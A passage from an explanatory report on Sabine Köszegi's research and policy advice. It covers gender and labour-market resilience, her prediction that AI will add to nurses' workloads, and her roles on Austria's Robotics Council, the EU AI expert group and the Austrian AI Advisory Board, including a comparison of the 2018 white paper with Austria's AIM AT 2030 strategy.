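Nobody has shown that each part of the circle leads to the next. Most of the figures describe one part at a single point in time, and none measures whether women's lower use of AI strengthens stereotypes among the next generation. The paper is more convincing as an account of several inequalities that could reinforce each other than as a forecast.

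### After the pandemic

Köszegi and Gómez-Herrera returned to the subject after COVID-19. With two other co-authors, they argue in *Gender equality and reboundability in the labour market* (2023) that more equal countries recover faster from shocks. "Reboundability" means that men's and women's participation in the labour market returns to its earlier level. Women held 56% of the jobs in the sectors that closed during the pandemic and did most of the extra care work at home. If they already earned less or worked fewer hours, it made financial sense for them to be the ones who stayed home.

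The paper recommends affordable childcare, paid parental leave, flexible hours and taxes that do not discourage second earners from working. It presents no new data, and suggests that other researchers test the idea by comparing an index of gender equality with a measure of resilience.

Their case for flexible work needs some qualification. They cite a study in which women who could use flexitime were half as likely as others to cut their hours after having a child. However, *Remote Work Solidifies Traditional Roles*, on 190researchblog, describes later German research by Jean-Victor Alipour, who found that working from home did not make men and women more equal. These findings can both be true because flexitime lets people choose when they work, while remote work changes where they work. Surveillance may be another drawback of remote work, since EIGE reports that 36% of women who telework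 say their employer monitors them digitally, compared with 31% of men.

### The nurse's paperwork

Köszegi doubts that AI will give people in ordinary jobs more time for creative work. She thinks they will more likely have to do more in less time. She expressed these views in *Aber die positive Botschaft ist* ("But the positive message is"), a July 2025 interview for AMS, Austria's public employment service.

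Köszegi gives the example of a nurse who spends four hours of a ten-hour day on documentation. With AI, the nurse only has to check and complete the records, which takes one hour. The nurse could spend the three saved hours with patients, but Köszegi expects each nurse to be assigned more patients instead, because nurses are scarce.

Suppose the nurse has six patients, a number invented here, and each new patient adds paperwork. The table compares what Köszegi hopes for with what she expects.

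| | Without AI | AI, same patients | AI, more patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Care per patient | 60 min | 90 min | 60 min |
| Total care | 6 h | 9 h | 8 h |
| Documentation | 4 h | 1 h | 1 h 20 min |
| Time left over | 0 | 0 | 40 min |

With eight patients, the nurse spends two more hours a day on care, but each patient gets no more time than before. Köszegi adds that documentation gives nurses time to sit down, reflect and recover from the emotional demands of the job. A time study would miss this benefit of tedious work.

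This is a prediction rather than a finding, and it leaves out the benefit to the two additional patients, which is large if they would otherwise have had no nurse. Whether the nurse gets a break depends more on staffing rules than on the software, which matters for the documentation prototype from Köszegi's own Caring Robots project.

She is also unsure that AI will create enough new jobs to replace those it removes. She cites an estimate that employers could automate 5% to 10% of jobs in the coming years, and she considers even 5% serious. Care and education need workers, but she argues that these sectors cannot achieve the gains from automation that others can. She asks how to move money from the sectors that gain to the ones that need staff, starting with decent wages. The nurse in her example saves three hours through automation, so her claim about care is too strong. It is more plausible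 if she means that software cannot take over the care itself.

The US payroll data that Köszegi showed in her 2026 talk fit her worry about lost jobs, at least for young workers. But a relative fall in employment in exposed occupations does not show whether those workers found jobs elsewhere, so the data do not settle her doubt about replacement jobs.

Köszegi is more hopeful about people who face language barriers. She calls AI democratizing because it can help them into jobs they could not otherwise get, provided that as many workers as possible have easy access to it. She notes that women and older people are at a disadvantage in AI skills, and suggests that AMS offer training.

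Newer research supports her concern about women's skills. In *The Gender Gap in Digital Skills at Work*, Whelan, Brosnan and McGuinness (2026) found that differences in education and occupation explain more of the gap in highly digital work, but that part of it remains unexplained. The study measures the skills people use at work, not job losses. They also found that younger women face larger gaps in advanced digital skills than older workers do, so the problem will not disappear as older workers retire.

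## Which bodies has she advised on AI, and what came of the advice?

Since 2017, Köszegi has advised governments on technology and work through three main expert bodies: Austria's Robotics Council, the European Commission's AI HLEG and the Austrian government's AI Advisory Board. These bodies can only advise. Their members agree on papers jointly, so a recommendation does not show what Köszegi herself thought. She has given her own opinions in public, where she was fairly critical of Austria's AI strategy.

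### The Robotics Council

Jörg Leichtfried, then Austria's minister for transport and innovation, set up the council in 2017 and made Köszegi its chair. His ministry (BMVIT) presented it that August at the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference, and the council formally constituted itself on 24 October. In *Zurück aus der Zukunft* ("Back from the future"), a 2021 episode of the Austrian Parliament's discussion program Politik am Ring, Köszegi recalled that Austria was ahead of the rest of Europe at the time and that Swiss radio called her to ask what a robot council did.

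The BMVIT fact sheet that introduced the members, *Akzeptanz von Robotern* ("Acceptance of robots"), also gives the results of a survey of 1,000 people. Two thirds agreed that Austria needed a comprehensive strategy for dealing with robots. About 30% were worried or annoyed about robots in everyday life, but 54% of those with jobs felt that way about robots at work, the area that Köszegi studied. Many also rejected robots for some medical tasks, and 77% would probably or certainly not let one give them an injection.

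The council had nine members by late 2018. The deputy chair was Matthias Scheutz, who studies human–robot interaction at Tufts University in the United States. The others included the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, the robot psychologist Martina Mara, a specialist in law and computing, and engineers. The Chamber of Labour and the Federation of Austrian Industries represented employees and industry on the council.

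The ministry asked the council to identify the opportunities and risks of robots and AI, and to send the minister regular recommendations on economic conditions, law, harm prevention and public information. The council decided to address the whole government because schools, welfare and labour law were outside the ministry's control.

### What the white paper recommended

The Robotics Council's first written statement was a November 2018 white paper, *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten* ("Positively shaping Austria's future with robotics and artificial intelligence"). It called for a national strategy and set out what the strategy should contain.

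The chapter on work is closest to Köszegi's own field. At the time, newspapers often quoted a forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that automation threatened almost half of all jobs. The council considered such forecasts too high because they treated each occupation as a single unit, although most jobs include some tasks that a machine can do and some that it cannot. It preferred estimates that automation threatened 9% of jobs in Austria and 14% in OECD countries. The OECD expected about another 32% of jobs to change considerably.

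The council therefore treated retraining as a more pressing concern than unemployment. It cited a World Economic Forum survey in which companies expected 54% of their employees to need some retraining by 2022, and 10% to need more than a year. It also noted that software could both help and harm the same workers. A taxi driver with a navigation system no longer has to know the city, which opens the job to more people but may make it less secure. The council wanted the government to counter insecure employment and to remove the barriers that keep women out of technical careers.

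The council held that machines neither can nor should carry moral responsibility, so people must keep it. It added that developers should still build ethical limits into the machines. A person or company would still be legally liable for damage, whether as owner, user or manufacturer. The council suggested stricter maintenance duties and more use of product liability, and did not consider legal personhood for robots urgent.

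It also called for AI systems to be transparent to the extent that transparency was technically possible and protected the people concerned. It mentioned two methods that experts were discussing. An "ethical black box" would store the rules and information behind a decision so that someone could explain it later. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed the result, for instance that the bank would have approved their loan if their income had been €200 a month higher.

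The council was most worried about software that predicts individuals' behaviour. Companies and courts abroad were already using it to judge job applicants and to estimate whether offenders would reoffend. Such software may reproduce old prejudices in its data, and often nobody can trace how it weighed each factor. The council recommended tools for certifying and auditing AI, and protected test environments for sensitive uses.

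In 2020 the Austrian employment service AMS planned to have software calculate job seekers' chances of finding work. Critics objected that it would discriminate against certain groups. AMS denied that the system used AI. Rules for AI depend heavily on what the law counts as AI, although a low score causes a job seeker the same problem either way.

One weakness of the white paper is its treatment of priorities, which left the hardest choices to the government. The council argued that a small country must concentrate its research on a few areas, but described those areas only as "yet to be defined". It also asked for "significant" public investment without naming a sum.

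The second is the council's assessment that general intelligence was out of reach for the methods known at the time. That judgment has held up poorly, because the general-purpose AI models of the 2020s grew out of the deep neural networks that the paper describes. The council's main advice on method, which did not depend on this forecast, has held up much better. The council thought long-term planning was impossible in such a fast-moving field, so it recommended developing the strategy in steps, constantly monitoring research and making regular corrections.

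### From white paper to strategy

The government reacted within weeks. On 23 November 2018 two ministers, Norbert Hofer and Margarete Schramböck, asked the cabinet to approve work on a strategy, Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030 (AIM AT 2030). Their submission, BMVIT/BMDW's *Bundesstrategie für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018) ("Federal strategy for artificial intelligence"), named the white paper as one basis for the strategy, along with international studies and a European Commission paper. The ministers also promised to coordinate closely with the council.

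This shows that the white paper reached the cabinet, but not how much influence it had. Some goals in the submission, such as recognizing, cushioning or preventing dangers in good time, match the council's ideas almost word for word. But the same wording was already in the mandate under which BMVIT had set up the council, so the ministry may have reused its own text. The ministers also wanted to introduce AI in police work. The white paper had not proposed this, and had used predictions about offenders as an example of an ethically doubtful practice.

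Seven working groups were to finish the strategy by the third quarter of 2019, but the government did not present it until August 2021. The final document, *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) ("The federal government's strategy for artificial intelligence"), came from BMK, the climate ministry, which by then was also responsible for innovation. It has three goals: to use AI for the common good, to make Austria a recognized place for AI research, and to keep its economy competitive.

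The table compares some of the council's main recommendations with the strategy.

| Robotics Council, 2018 | AIM AT 2030, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Develop the strategy in steps and keep correcting it | Calls itself "agile" and open to changes |
| Involve citizens in developing the strategy | More than 160 experts took part; promises citizens a part in carrying it out |
| Choose clear priorities for research and investment | Lists eleven fields of application, from farming to space |
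| Leave ethical responsibility with people | Schramböck's foreword: people must always make official decisions that directly affect others |
| Coordinate closely with the EU | Builds on the EU's coordinated plan for AI |

The strategy agrees most with the white paper on method and on Europe, and least on priorities. Even where the two agree, the ideas may not have come from the council, since 160 other experts contributed and many governments were discussing the same ideas. A small but clear trace of the white paper appears in the strategy's definition of AI, which mentions the council by name for its description of AI systems as "autonomous cognitive systems".

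Schramböck's promise about official decisions also protects people less than it seems to because, as Köszegi argued in her work on autonomy, an employee formally in charge may simply pass on the software's decision.

### Her verdict on the strategy

Köszegi gave her opinion of the government's strategy on 18 October 2021, when she appeared on Politik am Ring with members of all five parties in Parliament. She was still chair of the council advising the government.

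She said the strategy had come very late and that Austria was last in Europe. She blamed two changes of government and an interim cabinet of experts for the delay. She regretted that the strategy set hardly any priorities and said it lacked concrete measures for infrastructure such as secure data networks. Its list of eleven fields supports her criticism about priorities, though Leonore Gewessler, the climate minister, named "AI for Green", or AI for environmental purposes, as the focus for the coming years.

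Others were harsher. Several research institutions called the strategy a bitter disappointment in a joint statement. Clemens Wasner of the association AI Austria said that Austria had only a declaration of intent, a stage other countries had reached in 2018. He said Germany, Italy and Slovenia had already budgeted hundreds of millions of euros for concrete measures.

Maria Theresia Niss, an MP for the governing People's Party, replied that Austria was spending €160 million on research in this area that year. Gerhard Deimek of the opposition Freedom Party said that the €200 million a year mentioned at the strategy's launch was not in the budget. Both could be right, because general research programs also fund AI projects. But researchers win that funding in open competition, so it does not show that the government has chosen any priorities.

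Niss also defended the lack of detail by calling the strategy agile and saying the specifics would follow. This turned the council's advice on method into an excuse. The council had wanted a step-by-step strategy so that the government could begin quickly with measures that promised early results and learn from them, but the strategy contained no first steps to learn from.

Köszegi also complained that nobody was discussing how automation would transform work. She cited studies in which it would eliminate 10% to 15% of jobs but affect almost 90%. She wanted heavy investment in education from kindergarten to university, and said that handing out tablets was not enough. When asked whether AI was a job killer, she said no, but by 2025 she doubted that it would create enough new jobs to replace the old ones.

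Complaints about the strategy continued in October 2022, when Brandstätter and Hoyos-Trauttmansdorff (2022) criticized its vague goals and slow implementation in a parliamentary question titled *österreichische KI-Strategie* ("Austrian AI strategy"). They asked for a table showing the status of every measure, and Gewessler (2022) replied that December. The strategy is by design never complete, and in February 2023 MPs followed up by asking which measures were finished, not merely under way. Gewessler (2023) answered in April.

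By then the council no longer existed. *policy advising*, Coeckelbergh's list of his advisory posts, gives his membership as 2017 to 2021, and Köszegi's time as chair also ended in 2021. It is unclear why the council ended. Its members had planned for continuous monitoring and correction of the strategy, but the council ended just as that work should have begun.

### The European expert group

Köszegi was a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) from 2018 to 2020. The Commission had announced a European AI strategy in April 2018, along with draft ethics guidelines. The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019 and its Policy and Investment Recommendations that June. It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.

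Coeckelbergh also belonged to both bodies, so two of the Robotics Council's nine members worked in Vienna and Brussels at the same time. This makes it hard to tell which body influenced the other. The white paper came out before the group's guidelines, and the council recommended close contact with the group, but the council also adopted the Commission's goals for AI without reservation as goals for Austria.

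Austria's AI strategy, AIM AT 2030, draws more on the European vocabulary than on the council's own. One of its two main parts, covering ethics, law, work, standards, security and public dialogue, is titled "Trustworthy AI". The council's term "autonomous cognitive systems" appears only as an example in a definition.

Köszegi has said that the group argued for a long time about whether Europe should concentrate its money in a few large AI research centres or strengthen a network of existing institutions, and finally recommended the network. A few centres could offer researchers more computing power and more colleagues in one place. A network keeps talent and money from moving to a few cities, which appeals to smaller countries. Köszegi told the MPs that Austria had excellent researchers in Vienna, Graz, Linz, Innsbruck and Klagenfurt, and a network would give each of these cities a chance.

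A network still requires choices, because the group's idea, as she explained it, was to build on existing strengths. A country that doesn't decide what its strengths are can make little use of this advice, which is why she regretted the lack of priorities in AIM AT 2030.

She also made her own case for the European approach. Europe has no Google or Facebook and less access to data, she said, but it is strong in fields such as automation and sensors and trains its engineers well. She argued that it therefore need not compete with China on China's terms. If Europe sets high ethical standards that respect human rights, she said, consumers will be willing to pay for the quality, and Europe can set standards for the world. Helmut Brandstätter, an MP for the liberal party NEOS, interrupted to say he could not see any common European story.

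Her argument has two parts, and the one about consumers is weaker. People can pay extra for trustworthy AI only if they can recognize it, and many of the services that use the most personal data are free. The argument works better for industrial customers. A Siemens representative said on the same program that machine exporters needed uniform rules on what they could do with AI, preferably for the whole EU. Such a company benefits from common standards even if consumers don't know about them.

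The Commission proposed rules of this kind in April 2021, in the first draft of the EU AI Act. According to Wasner, the draft sorted uses of AI into four classes of risk. Software for maintaining machines needed no certificate. A chatbot had to identify itself as a machine. Systems for personnel decisions needed certification, and the draft banned some uses, such as biometric mass surveillance.

Köszegi defended this approach against the worry that regulation would drive researchers away. She said that many uses of AI, such as optimizing a process in a cement works, carry no risk to people, and that the strict rules applied only to very sensitive areas. The Robotics Council had also separated harmless uses from sensitive ones in 2018, to identify where Austria could introduce AI quickly and where it should test first. The EU draft instead used the distinction to determine what companies must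 prove and what they may not do.

She was more worried about enforcement, because Austria would need many officials who could judge whether an AI system met the rules, and even experts disagreed about how to make such systems transparent and explainable. A certificate for a hiring program, for example, protects applicants only if the person who checks the program understands it.

### The AI Advisory Board

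Köszegi was among the members of the AI Advisory Board that the federal government presented in December 2023. She also chairs the Austrian UNESCO Commission's advisory board on AI ethics and belongs to the City of Vienna's pool of AI advisers.

In 2024 the board and FORWIT, the federal council for research, science, innovation and technology, published joint recommendations for the next government. They first called for a complete overhaul of AIM AT 2030. They also asked the government to make the sensible use of AI a top priority in every field, especially in small and medium-sized companies, and to consider AI's electricity demand and effects on society.

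The call for a complete overhaul reflects badly on a strategy that was meant to be revised constantly. Changes in the technology may partly explain it, since the government wrote AIM AT 2030 before chatbots such as ChatGPT brought AI into ordinary offices. But the Robotics Council had proposed constant revision precisely because it expected the technology to change quickly. The council had also asked the government in 2018 to pay special attention to small and medium-sized companies, and six years later a second advisory body that included Köszegi was still asking for this.
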